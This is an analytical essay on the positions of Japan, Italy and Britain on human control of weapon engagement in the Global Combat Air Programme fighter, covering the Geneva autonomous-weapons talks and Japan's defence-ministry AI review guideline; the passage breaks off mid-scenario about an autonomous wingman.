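# Japanese, Italian and British positions on human control of weapons in the Global Combat Air Programme

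## The shared fighter and the question of who decides to fire

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is a joint project of the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan to build a combat aircraft that is due in service in 2035. Prime ministers Rishi Sunak, Giorgia Meloni and Fumio Kishida launched it on 9 December 2022 with a statement published by the UK government as *Joint Statement from Prime Ministers of UK, Italy and Japan* (2022). In his *2022 Statement on Tempest Aircraft*, Ben Wallace (2022), then the British defence secretary, described GCAP as a merger of Japan's F-X fighter project with existing British and Italian work on the aircraft Britain calls Tempest. According to Edgewing's *Global Combat Air Programme*, the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO) manages the programme and a three-nation company leads the design.

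In July 2026 Japan, Italy and Britain placed a £4.6 billion development contract for the fighter, according to *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026). *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Germany wants to join as a full partner after losing its own fighter project with France and Spain. The existing partners have made it a priority to deliver the first aircraft on schedule in 2035.

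GCAP is more than one aircraft. In the *Joint Leaders’ Statement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the three leaders hoped that the fighter would be "the centrepiece of a wider combat air system". De Guida and Sanders (2025), officers who have worked on the system's requirements, give the clearest public account of it in *Global Combat Air Programme*. They compare the crewed fighter to a quarterback, who directs an American football team's attack. It can strike on its own, but it works best when it coordinates other aircraft, including uncrewed wingmen that fly with it and carry sensors or weapons. De Guida and Sanders list computing as one of five kinds of payload, along with weapons, non-kinetic effects, sensors and communications, and they expect the aircraft to perform tasks "with more autonomy than ever before". They do not mention AI by name. Its most obvious use in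 such an aircraft is to merge what many sensors pick up into one picture and rank the contacts so that a pilot can keep up.

Software that ranks contacts could, with little more technical work, choose among them, and the three governments have declared different limits on this. Japan refuses to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Italy wants to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and to regulate the rest. Britain asks for human involvement that suits the context. Because all three are buying one design, the question is whether their commitments differ when engineers apply them and, if so, whether the differences limit how the shared aircraft assigns the decision to fire.

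### One attack, step by step

Engagement authority is the power to decide to attack a particular target, together with the rules on who or what may exercise that power. The question of who or what holds it would arise, for example, if a GCAP fighter flew towards a defended coast with two uncrewed wingmen, one carrying missiles for use against air-defence radars.

The attack begins with *detection*, when a receiver on one wingman picks up radar pulses from the shore. Software already does this on every modern combat aircraft, since no pilot could make sense of the raw signals. The next step is *identification*, in which the software compares the pulses with a library of known radars and reports a probable match with the fire-control radar of a missile battery. Software can do this well where the library is good and the enemy uses the equipment that the library's compilers expected. But the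 match shows only what kind of radar is transmitting, not whether the battery stands beside a hospital or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

The formation has now found five radars and has four missiles, so someone or something must *select* which radar to attack, with which missile and from which aircraft. Software can rank the options by threat and range, and it could also make the selection itself.

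The next step is *authorisation*, in which someone with the authority judges that this radar is a lawful target at this moment, that attacking it fits the mission's orders and that the attack is worth making. Traditionally, that person is the pilot or a commander on the ground or in another aircraft. A designer could replace this judgement with a software rule to attack if the match exceeds a set confidence and the radar lies inside a set area. If engagement authority passes from a person to a machine, it does so at this step.

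*Release* is already partly automatic. Flight computers calculate whether the missile can reach the target and when it should leave the aircraft, and the pilot presses a button to consent to a sequence that the computers then run. After that the missile steers itself. It may still be possible to *abort*, which before release means holding fire and afterwards requires a missile that can receive a signal, a person who has noticed a reason to send one, and enough time. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre per second, so a shot from 30 kilometres away leaves roughly half a minute.

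Software could in principle perform every step in this chain, and it has performed some of them for decades. The steps are also harder to separate in a cockpit than on paper. A pilot who approves one of five radars on a screen as a target has not seen the forty contacts that the software discarded, or the ones it misread, and people under time pressure tend to accept what a machine proposes. A human can therefore keep full control of authorisation even though software has already made much of the decision in earlier steps.

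The international debate therefore considers several steps together. The *critical functions* of a weapon are identifying, selecting and engaging (attacking) a target. The term excludes navigation, take-off and the detection of signals. Nigeria's delegate used it for exactly these three functions in a session on 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States Department of Defense leaves out identification in a 2023 directive that Sari (2026) cites among several rival definitions, and counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

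### Three degrees of human control

Military writers usually sort weapons by what is left for a person to do once the critical functions are running.

Under the tightest form of control, usually called "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack. The machine may find the target, recommend it and aim at it, but it cannot fire without that approval. The crews of the Royal Air Force's armed Reaper drones worked this way from a ground station.

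In a looser arrangement, called "human on the loop", the weapon goes through the whole sequence unless a human supervisor stops it. The Phalanx gun on British and Japanese warships has an automatic mode of this kind. It detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without a fresh order for each, while a sailor can switch it off. Navies accept this because a missile close to the ship leaves no time for a person to approve each shot, and because little else at sea resembles one. How useful this veto is depends on how many seconds the supervisor has and what the supervisor can see.

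In the loosest arrangement, a person only sets limits beforehand. A commander chooses the type of target, the area and the duration, then launches a weapon that finds and attacks whatever fits. Israel's Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, circles over a chosen area and dives on a radar whose signals match its stored list. Some writers call this "human out of the loop", which is a little misleading, since someone chose the area and the list. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed in 2023 that states should restrict the types of target and the duration and scope of such operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. A weapon that hunts one model of radar over open sea for ten minutes has much tighter limits than one that hunts vehicles in a city for a day, though this scheme counts both as having the same degree of human control.

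A single aircraft can move between the three arrangements during one flight, and the GCAP formation seems particularly likely to do so. De Guida and Sanders stress that radio transmissions give an aircraft away, that the formation nonetheless depends on them, and that the fighter must be able to carry on when it is isolated inside defended airspace. The pilot in the crewed aircraft may then be the only human within reach, with no headquarters to ask. If a wingman loses its link to the fighter, or the pilot keeps the radio silent to stay hidden, nobody can approve or stop the wingman's next shot, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do. A wingman that holds fire when the link drops stays under the pilot's control, while one that continues with its last instructions has moved into the third arrangement, even if it is marketed as something else.

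### The law and the talks in Geneva

The applicable law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty to which Britain, Italy and Japan are parties, sets out the three IHL rules that matter most here.

*Distinction* requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precaution* requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

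These rules apply to different parts of the imagined mission. Distinction matters most during identification, the task at which software is most likely to be competent, at least when the target is as distinctive as a military radar. Proportionality applies at authorisation and is much harder to turn into code, because the attacker has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without a common unit, and the advantage of destroying one radar changes with the rest of the battle. The duty to cancel assumes that a person or a system is still monitoring the attack. None of the three rules explicitly requires a human to fire the weapon, so governments that agree on the law can still disagree about whether a machine may do so.

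They have taken that disagreement to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) began there in 2014. In 2016 the parties created a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose history Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces. Since 2023 the Group's task has been to draft elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", which lets states take part whether or not they want a treaty. The Group adopted a report in September 2026, but in November the CCW's parties could not agree to open negotiations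 on a binding ban.

No agreed international definition of LAWS exists. Broadly, the term covers weapons that, once activated, perform the critical functions without further human intervention. In the United Nations transcript of the closing session, the Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, calls paragraph 25 of the September report a "working characterization" of these weapons. Türkiye said for the record at the same session that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. Some accounts of the report suggest that states have gone further than this. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which carried an agency story, described a text "defining" these weapons.

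The characterization still gives some idea of where a GCAP formation might fall. It covers systems that *can* identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch explained that the system's intended purpose does not matter. On that reading, a fighter and its wingmen with a fully automatic attack mode would fit the description even if their air force ordered pilots to approve every shot. The chair also made a distinction within the third degree of control. A system remains within the characterization if the people planning an attack have named only a class of targets and the machine determines which objects in that class to attack, but not if the planners have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. Ordering a wingman to destroy the three radars on a given headland therefore differs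 from ordering it to destroy any radar of that type along the coast.

The text is looser about what counts as "a system". Earlier drafts required the parts to form a functionally integrated whole, but the final version requires only that weapons and other components operate together. Aurel Sari, a specialist in military law, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the combination that qualifies as a system may change from one attack to the next. GCAP's designers are planning such a network, in which one wingman may find the radar, the fighter's computer may identify it and a second wingman may fire. Sari adds that equipment with no weapon of its own could then count as part of a weapon system, and so require the legal review that Additional Protocol I prescribes for new weapons. In the imagined mission,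 that would include the wingman that carried only the receiver.

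## Japan's refusal to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement

Japan says it does not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Because this promise covers development, it applies directly to the GCAP aircraft, which Japanese engineers are helping to design. Its scope depends on the word "completely" and on two clauses that the government attached to the phrase in 2024.

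### How the promise changed between 2016 and 2024

In April 2016 Japan's delegation told an informal meeting of experts in Geneva that the government did not plan to build "robots with humans out of the loop" that might kill indiscriminately. The Government of Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), submitted to the GGE on 22 March that year, records the statement in a footnote. By then Japan was promising not to develop "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Nobushige Takamizawa, Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, repeated this promise three days later as the GGE's session opened. According to the Associated Press' *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019), Takamizawa also mentioned the "positive effects" of autonomous weapons under human oversight, such as saving labour and reducing collateral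 damage.

In 2019, Japan wanted rules only for weapons that met all three of its conditions: they were lethal, fully autonomous and without meaningful human control. It suggested counting as lethal only those weapons designed to kill people directly, arguing that wider rules would lead states to evade them. A missile built to destroy radars might fall outside that definition, even if it killed the radar's crew. Japan said it would develop and operate autonomous weapons that remained under meaningful human control. It also argued against restricting highly automated weapons already in service, on the ground that their designers had ensured such control. That exemption seems to cover the Phalanx guns on Japanese warships, which in automatic mode fire unless a sailor stops them, so Japan probably never thought that meaningful control required a person to approve every shot.

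The current wording comes from the Government of Japan's *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies*, dated 24 May 2024, which answered the Secretary-General's request for states' views on LAWS. In it, Japan replaces "meaningful human control" with "human involvement", explaining that states use each of the terms "control", "judgement" and "supervision" in several senses and disagree about which to adopt.

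A ban on weapons that operate *completely* without human involvement is narrower than a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, unless the attached clauses make up the difference, because a person can be involved in an attack without meaningfully controlling it. For example, an operator who switches a weapon on and learns nothing more about what it does is involved but hardly in control. The 2024 position is stronger in another respect, because Japan now holds that no state should be allowed to develop or use such weapons, whereas in 2019 it spoke about its own plans and called international rules desirable.

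### The argument, premise by premise

Japan concedes that IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement, so it has to derive the need for it from the law's other requirements.

Japan starts from the practical concern that, without human involvement, a weapon may not operate as its users intend and may unexpectedly harm civilians. It later says the most important aspect of human involvement is that commanders and operators can use a weapon as they intend. This is a claim about reliability, and it holds better for some weapons than others. Reliability also depends on design and testing, so a badly designed missile can go astray while a pilot watches it, and a well-tested one can do what the commander wanted without supervision.

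Japan then points out that IHL binds the parties to a conflict, not individual machines. Hardly anyone disputes this. A state that launches a fully autonomous weapon is still a party to the conflict and still bound by the law, just as it is when it lays a minefield, so it cannot excuse itself by blaming the machine. But this does not show that a person has to approve each attack.

Japan's more important argument is that when a weapon operates completely without human involvement, it may be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible for the consequences. Suppose that a GCAP wingman destroys a coastal radar and the blast kills patients in a hospital next door. The fighter's computer had identified the radar, a planner had drawn the search area the night before, and the pilot was out of radio contact. It would not be obvious to investigators who was responsible. Japan's remedy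 is to operate weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control", so that investigators can trace each outcome to a person.

However, an air force could meet that demand for accountability simply by making whoever orders the launch answerable for everything the weapon attacks. That officer might be hundreds of kilometres away and never see a target. Accountability is a good reason to have a named person in the chain of command, but a weaker reason to have that person look at each target.

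Japan's last premise against such weapons is technological. It believes that, "at least in the present moment", lethal weapons operating completely without human involvement "have not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance with IHL". In July 2024, Yeni Şafak's *Japan takes stand against fully autonomous lethal weapons* reported that a senior ministry official had given Kyodo News much the same reason, saying that Japan currently saw no assurance that these weapons would comply. Both statements describe the technology of 2024 and could become untrue as it improves. If trials in 2032 showed that an uncrewed aircraft told military radars from civilian ones more reliably than tired pilots did, this premise would fail. The premises about accountability would still hold, but they require only a responsible officer, so they do less than this one to keep a human close to the individual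 attack.

In the same paragraph, Japan argues that weapons with some autonomous functions can reduce human error, improve compliance with IHL and save labour, provided that they include appropriate human judgement and operate under a responsible chain of command. Immediately afterwards, "in light of these points", it promises not to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, so its refusal and its enthusiasm for autonomy form a single position. Japan has an obvious motive for this enthusiasm. The Ministry of Defense's *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), a briefing to the government's expert panel, calls a reduction in the number of Self-Defense Forces (SDF) personnel unavoidable in the medium to long term because the population eligible for recruitment is shrinking.

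### One condition or three

Japan says states should not be permitted to develop or use two kinds of weapon. The first is weapons that cannot be used in accordance with IHL, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The second is lethal autonomous weapons that "operate completely without human involvement". Japan adds that these weapons "do not involve an appropriate level of human judgment" and "cannot be operated within a responsible chain of human command and control".

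The clauses might be extra conditions, so that the ban covers only weapons that fit all three descriptions. A very small human role would then be enough to exempt a weapon. If a pilot sends an uncrewed wingman to attack any military vehicle it finds in a city over the next 24 hours, there is some human involvement, because the pilot chose the city, and a chain of command, because the pilot acted on orders. The ban would not apply, however little judgement the pilot exercised. The word "cannot" weakens the ban further, because it limits the ban to weapons that nobody *could* operate within a chain of command, and armed forces rarely buy such weapons. The ban would cover little more than machines that begin attacks without anyone's orders, which commanders have little reason to want.

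Alternatively, the clauses define operating completely without human involvement as leaving no place for appropriate human judgement or responsible command. This reading makes the ban considerably wider. The pilot who sent the wingman over the city was involved in the everyday sense, but could not have judged the individual attacks or foreseen who would be standing near the vehicles, so the weapon might well fall under the ban. A wingman sent to attack one model of radar over open sea for ten minutes probably would not. The line between the two cases depends on what counts as "appropriate", which Japan leaves open. It accepts that meaningful involvement may vary with a weapon's characteristics, performance and operational status, and with future technology.

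The wording gives some support to each view. Three features support reading it as a single condition. The clauses follow a comma and begin with "which", the usual English form for describing something already identified. Japan also quotes the short phrase without either clause when it recalls its promise, as if the phrase were complete. And when Japan discusses human involvement at length, it links the three ideas, stating that commanders need enough information, and a form of involvement that lets them exercise appropriate judgement, for the chain of command to work properly.

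However, "completely" is an odd word to use if too little human judgement is enough on its own to ban a weapon. The single-condition reading still fits the paper as a whole better and is probably the intended one. But a later government that wanted more freedom could use the text to argue that a weapon is banned only if it meets all three conditions, so the narrower ban is the safer guide to what Japan has firmly given up.

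Japan's repeated promise about autonomous weapons is also limited because it mentions only development, whereas Japan undertakes not to research, develop or operate weapons whose use is unlawful. Buying an autonomous weapon abroad would not literally break the promise, although it would be hard to reconcile with Japan's view that states should not use such weapons at all.

### The weapons in between

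Most designs that GCAP's engineers might realistically propose fall outside the ban if it is read narrowly, but inside the wider class of weapons that Japan thinks the Geneva talks are about. Japan's description of that class is close to the working characterization that the GGE reached in 2026: lethal weapons that can perform all the critical functions after activation without further help from an operator. Israel's Harpy fits that description, but it may not operate *completely* without human involvement, since people choose its search area and its list of radars.

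For lawful weapons of this sort, Japan wants restrictions or other measures to reduce risk. It particularly stresses limits on the types of target and on the operation's duration, geographical scope and scale, enforced through mechanisms that make a weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. For example, a GCAP wingman's mission file could restrict it to attacking one model of radar along a marked stretch of coast, for twenty minutes and with two missiles. When the time ran out, the wingman would make the missiles safe and return to base. Japan gives no such figures, and for detail it refers readers to draft articles it had written the year before with Britain, the United States and others.

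It also regards predictability as necessary for human judgement. A pilot who cannot foresee what a wingman will do has no basis for deciding whether to send it. The other measures it lists include minimising bias, monitoring abilities that a system learns in service, and training users.

These limits could shape the aircraft more than the ban does. They are also less strict, since a state may choose to reduce risks instead of restricting use, and none of the limits has a threshold. If commanders use an otherwise acceptable system illegally, Japan wants lawyers to judge the act separately from the legality of the weapon, so a single unlawful attack would not show that the weapon belonged in the forbidden category.

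Japan's promise not to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement does not cover software that only advises people. Japan asks states to keep the debate on LAWS apart from the debate on responsible military AI, since armed forces already use AI lawfully in tools that support decisions. The Government of Japan's *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists target detection and identification first among the seven fields in which the defence ministry concentrates its use of AI, and uncrewed assets are another. In the same paper, Japan says that AI is meant to support human decisions and that human involvement is essential. The promise therefore does not cover a program that reduces forty radar contacts to five and shows them to the pilot, even if the pilot accepts its first suggestion every time.

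### Critics in Geneva and Tokyo

In 2019 Human Rights Watch acknowledged that Japan often said it had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons and stressed meaningful human control. But it criticised Japan for neither supporting negotiations on a new treaty nor joining the 29 countries then calling for a ban. Mary Wareham, who led the organisation's work on the subject, urged the government to act on its statements.

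This objection concerns the promise's lack of legal force, which is slightly different from, but connected to, the criticism that it excludes very little. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, which it considers equivalent to banning every weapon that lacks such control. That ban would cover far more weapons than those that operate with no human involvement at all. By this standard, the 2024 wording excludes little, and on the three-condition reading it excludes almost nothing that an air force would order.

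Japan argues that it is difficult to define prohibitions by degree of autonomy alone, because autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing. It also argues that overly broad rules may lead states to evade them or may discourage civilian research, and that rules will not be effective if technologically advanced states reject them. For these reasons, it prefers agreed rules to a binding treaty. Weapons outside the ban must still comply with international humanitarian law and should be subject to limits on targets, time, area and scale.

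The point about the spectrum is reasonable, and it helps to explain why Japan ruled out only the weapons at the far end, where the absence of a human is easiest to recognise. But critics who accept this can still object that militaries have little wish to build such weapons, and that the designs they do want are subject only to recommended limits, with no figures.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, has discussed these weapons since 2015, according to Akimoto (2019), *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)*. The criticism in 2026 rests more on Japan's own policy of exclusive defence, under which the country may use force only when attacked and only to the minimum extent necessary. On 5 September, the newspaper Tokyo Shimbun argued in an editorial that large missile strikes on targets located by AI could not count as the minimum. It noted that AI makes mistakes,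 and cited reports that faulty targeting by an American system may have led to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran.

Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the Diet, objected that the military AI system the government planned to buy would not be bound by the policy of exclusive defence and might lead to pre-emptive attacks. Chinese state television reported the editorial in 央视新闻's *视频丨日本将AI用于军事 日媒批其或违背“专守防卫”原则* (2026) and Daimon's remarks in 央视新闻's *温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026). The broadcaster is openly hostile to Japanese rearmament and has good reason to select critics of it, but the worry is serious. Much of it concerns AI that helps people find and choose targets, which Japan's promise does not cover.

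### The pressure for speed in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the defence ministry published its analysis of the American and Israeli war with Iran. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, the ministry said the United States had made decisions faster by using AI to select targets and means of attack. The ministry concluded that the SDF must act to keep up with the speed of American decision-making.

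This ambition is hard to reconcile with giving people ample time for judgement. Once software has found and ranked the targets, human approval is often the slowest remaining step. A force that wants to keep pace with an ally can give the person approving attacks better information, ask for approval of groups of targets instead of single ones, or let attacks proceed unless someone objects. Each of these would be compatible with the narrow reading of Japan's promise.

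*令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), the Japanese Ministry of Defense's budget request for the 2027 financial year, puts AI first and uncrewed systems second among nine priorities. According to 央视新闻, a draft five-year programme provides for about 52,000 uncrewed systems from 2027 to 2031, including some 10,000 long-range drones for attacking targets on land. Japan's military has a shrinking number of personnel and would struggle to assign an operator to each system.

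The government intends to include the lessons of the Iran war in its revision of three documents adopted in December 2022: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The governing Liberal Democratic Party opened its internal debate on 11 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *自民、安保三文書の改定へ党内議論を開始* (2026). As of 4 December, the cabinet had not adopted the new versions. It was aiming for 18 December, with a report from its expert panel due the week before, according to 央视新闻's *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件* (2026). Without a final text, it is not yet known whether the revised strategy will keep, narrow or omit the promise.

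The ministry's *Defense AI Vision*, released on 27 November 2026, is the best indication of its thinking. It repeats Japan's declaration that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The sentence, as quoted in the news site 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), has no equivalent of "at least in the present moment". This is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that the promise would lapse as the technology improved, although the ministry was only restating an existing declaration. An earlier guideline, which Defence Minister Gen Nakatani announced in the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), covers how developers of AI equipment must apply such principles.

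*Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (Kyodo, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the new language on human oversight as stronger. The previous wording was "human involvement must be ensured", and the new wording is "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The new wording is stronger in that command is a more definite role than involvement. But it is less specific about what anyone has to do before a weapon fires, because a person can bear ultimate responsibility for an attack without having looked at the target.

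The ministry also plans to move away from having people merely check AI output. Instead, they are to set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and intervene when necessary. This could improve on the present arrangement, since checking easily becomes a formality, and the ministry wants training to stop its personnel from trusting automated proposals too readily. Applied to weapons, however, it closely resembles the looser forms of control, in which a human sets limits or holds a veto but does not approve each attack. The ministry does reject any command system for headquarters in which AI makes the decisions.

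The ministry has yet to write the implementation plan that will determine how far the new approach applies in the cockpit. One open question is what uncrewed systems should do when communications fail. The Vision calls for alternative means of continuing the mission, which could mean handing the task to a crewed aircraft or letting an uncrewed wingman continue alone.

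## How Japan's Ministry of Defense reviews AI in weapons development

The guideline that Nakatani announced on 6 June 2025 applies Japan's promise about lethal autonomous weapons to individual development projects. Officials first decide whether a project's AI affects a weapon. If it does, a panel reviews the project before work starts to determine whether the planned equipment would be lawful and would leave people an adequate role. The ministry cancels any project that fails this review. If a project passes, specialists examine its technology periodically until the equipment is ready for service.

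### The strategy behind the guideline

Japan's Ministry of Defense promised the guideline in July 2024, in its first AI strategy. The ministry believes AI cannot take in everything happening around people and work out what the problem is, so a person has to define it first. AI suits tasks that have something like a correct answer and enough good data to learn from. It is therefore suited to recognising a radar from its pulses but not to judging proportionality, because nobody could compile a set of correct answers about proportionality for the software to learn from.

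The ministry also warned that AI systems become less accurate when the data they encounter in use differ from their training data. It acknowledged that military data are far scarcer than civilian data and suggested using exercises to collect more. Although the strategy gave AI only a supporting role, it also included plans for AI to control uncrewed equipment and choose its actions. This goes beyond support, at least when nobody is in contact with the aircraft.

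The guideline was meant to turn Japan's international commitments into working rules. One of these was its refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Another was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding, US-led text that Japan joined in November 2023. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to train people not to trust automated systems too readily and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

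The guideline was also meant to attract private firms to defence research. In remarks published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, Nakatani said it should help manage risk across the ministry's research projects and show businesses what to expect if they took part. Haruka Tomida, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), had already argued that clear safety measures would make it easier for private firms to join, and that reluctance to use AI would put Japan at a strategic disadvantage. According to Hinata-Yamaguchi's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (2026), Japanese universities and companies have long hesitated to work with the armed forces, partly because they fear militarism and partly because they expect strict regulation.

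### Sorting projects by risk

Japan's Ministry of Defense, in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense Systems* (2025), applies its review procedure mainly to projects that build prototypes. Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability in the system the equipment is part of. If it does not, they class the equipment as low-risk, and the project office checks its own work against the technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings. Software that predicts when an engine will need repair would be classed as low-risk.

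Everything else goes to the legal and policy review, and only equipment that passes receives the label "high-risk". The label therefore means the ministry has already found the equipment acceptable in principle.

Whether software needs two reviews depends on what "affect" means. Software that aims a missile plainly affects a destructive function, but software that shows a pilot five radars as possible targets does so only through the pilot. A project office that wanted to avoid two reviews could argue that the pilot alone determines what the missile hits. It is more natural to read "affect" as covering both kinds of software, since a proposal that the pilot accepts changes where the missile goes, but the guideline has no example of a borderline case.

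The boundary of "the system" causes a difficulty similar to the one Sari found in the Geneva text. If one wingman carries the receiver and another carries the missiles, officials could treat them as separate systems and class the receiver's software as low-risk. Nobody would then have to ask whether the software left a person enough control over the attack.

### The legal and policy review

The project office has to bring its plans to this review at the concept stage, before the project begins. It presents the equipment's intended functions and uses to an internal meeting that makes the ministry's overall decisions on AI equipment. The reviewers include legal experts and the offices responsible for the subject. A diagram in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) labels both the reviewing body and the project manager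 it questions as part of the government.

Under Requirement A-1, reviewers ask whether the concept meets the legal duties to prevent unnecessary suffering and to respect distinction, proportionality and precaution. The ministry acknowledges that these duties apply to every weapon, but lists them because legal compliance has been a focus of the debate about new technology.

Requirement A-2, which concerns policy, excludes any lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. It also repeats the two clauses about judgement and command that made Japan's 2024 promise ambiguous. The reviewers' questions remove some of the ambiguity. Reviewers ask whether the concept allows "an appropriate level of human judgment to intervene" and ensures that the weapon operates within a responsible chain of human command. They ask separately whether the project is a weapon that operates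 completely without human involvement.

A design with a token human role might pass the question about complete autonomy and still fail the one about judgement. Reviewers who follow the list are therefore applying something close to the wider reading of Japan's promise, under which too little human judgement is enough to rule out a weapon. The guideline does not specify whether failing one question is enough to end a project.

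The English version is only a provisional translation, and the Japanese original could exclude more weapons. The English excludes weapons that "cannot be operated" within a responsible chain of command, which describes very few weapons. The Japanese wording used by Japan's Ministry of Defense is closer to "operation within the chain of command cannot be ensured". An aircraft that often loses contact with its commander could fit that description, even if the commander can control it well at other times.

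If the reviewers find a project ineligible, the ministry cancels the research and development at that point.

### The technical review

Projects that pass go on to Requirement B, a seven-part check that a prototype can continue to satisfy Requirement A once it is in service. AI specialists on the ministry's staff meet to question the project office before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before the equipment goes into operation. They may consult outside experts, the only people from the private sector who take part in judging a project.

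The parts most directly relevant to human control are B-1, on human responsibility, and B-2, on the operator's understanding of the system. The table lists their questions, slightly shortened, alongside those for A-2.

| Requirement | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| A-2: human involvement | Does the concept allow an appropriate level of human judgement to intervene, and ensure operation within a responsible chain of human command and control? |
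| | Is the project something other than a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement? |
| B-1: human responsibility | Does the design allow for "appropriate timing and degree" of operator involvement and control? |
| | Does it clearly define the roles of the AI and of the operator? |
| | Does it clearly define the operator's responsibility? |
| B-2: operator's understanding | Does the design let operators become proficient in the system's behaviour, performance range and operation? |
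| | Does it include measures to prevent excessive reliance on the AI? |
| | Does it let operators improve the system if they notice a malfunction while monitoring it? |

The remaining parts deal with bias in the data (B-3), records that allow later verification (B-4), reliability and testing (B-5), safety mechanisms (B-6) and compliance with the law during operation (B-7). To help project offices answer, the ministry refers them to a toolkit published by the US Department of Defense. It includes a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system, and software that scores how confident each prediction is and how unusual the input is. Both could be useful in designing a cockpit. Some of the other tools test for unfair treatment by race or gender and are of little use for radars.

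None of these questions has a pass mark. For example, reviewers ask whether the design includes measures against excessive reliance on AI, and a project office could answer yes by citing a warning message that pilots soon learn to ignore. But B-5 calls for tests with a variety of metrics, so reviewers could insist on evidence from trials. The ministry also does not specify what happens to a project that does badly at this stage, whereas a project that fails the legal and policy review must stop.

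### A wingman that proposes targets

Suppose that in 2028 the ministry wants to develop an armed, uncrewed wingman to attack coastal radars. Machine-learning software identifies the radars from their pulses and proposes targets to the pilot of a crewed fighter. The wingman cannot fire a missile at a target until the pilot has approved that specific target.

The software's proposals influence what the missiles hit, so officials should send the project to the legal and policy review. Under A-1, the reviewers would ask what happens if there is a hospital next to the radar. The project office might answer that each proposal will come with a recent satellite image and a map of protected sites, and that the pilot can cancel at any time before release. Without such safeguards, the software might correctly identify a military target but leave the pilot unable to judge proportionality.

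The wingman easily meets requirement A-2 because a pilot judges every target and acts under orders. The project therefore passes, and the ministry classifies the wingman as high-risk equipment.

The technical review raises harder questions. For example, the prototype might give the pilot four seconds to approve each proposal before it disappears. A pilot flying a fighter under attack cannot study a satellite image in that time, so under B-1 the reviewers could ask for a longer interval or fewer proposals at once. They could also ask whether the pilot can look at the contacts that the software discarded or sees only the proposed targets. The division of roles is fairly simple, since the software finds and ranks targets and the pilot authorises them, but responsibility is harder to settle. The project office needs to decide beforehand what the pilot is supposed to check, in case the software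 mistakes a civilian radar for a military one and reports 97 per cent confidence.

B-2 would be the most revealing test. In a simulator, the project office could mix in proposals it knows are wrong and count how many the pilots approve. If they approved nine out of ten, the pilots would have control in name only, even though the wingman had easily passed A-2. The guideline allows reviewers to act on such a result but does not require the project office to run the experiment.

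To satisfy B-5, reviewers would also want trials under jamming and against radars missing from the training data. To satisfy B-6, they would want missiles that stay safe if the link to the pilot fails. With enough changes to the display and the training, this wingman would probably pass the review.

### The same wingman with permission to fire

Suppose the software is also allowed to fire. While the link works, the pilot sees each target and has ten seconds to object. If the link fails, the wingman continues alone for up to twenty minutes, attacking any radar of a particular model along a marked stretch of coast.

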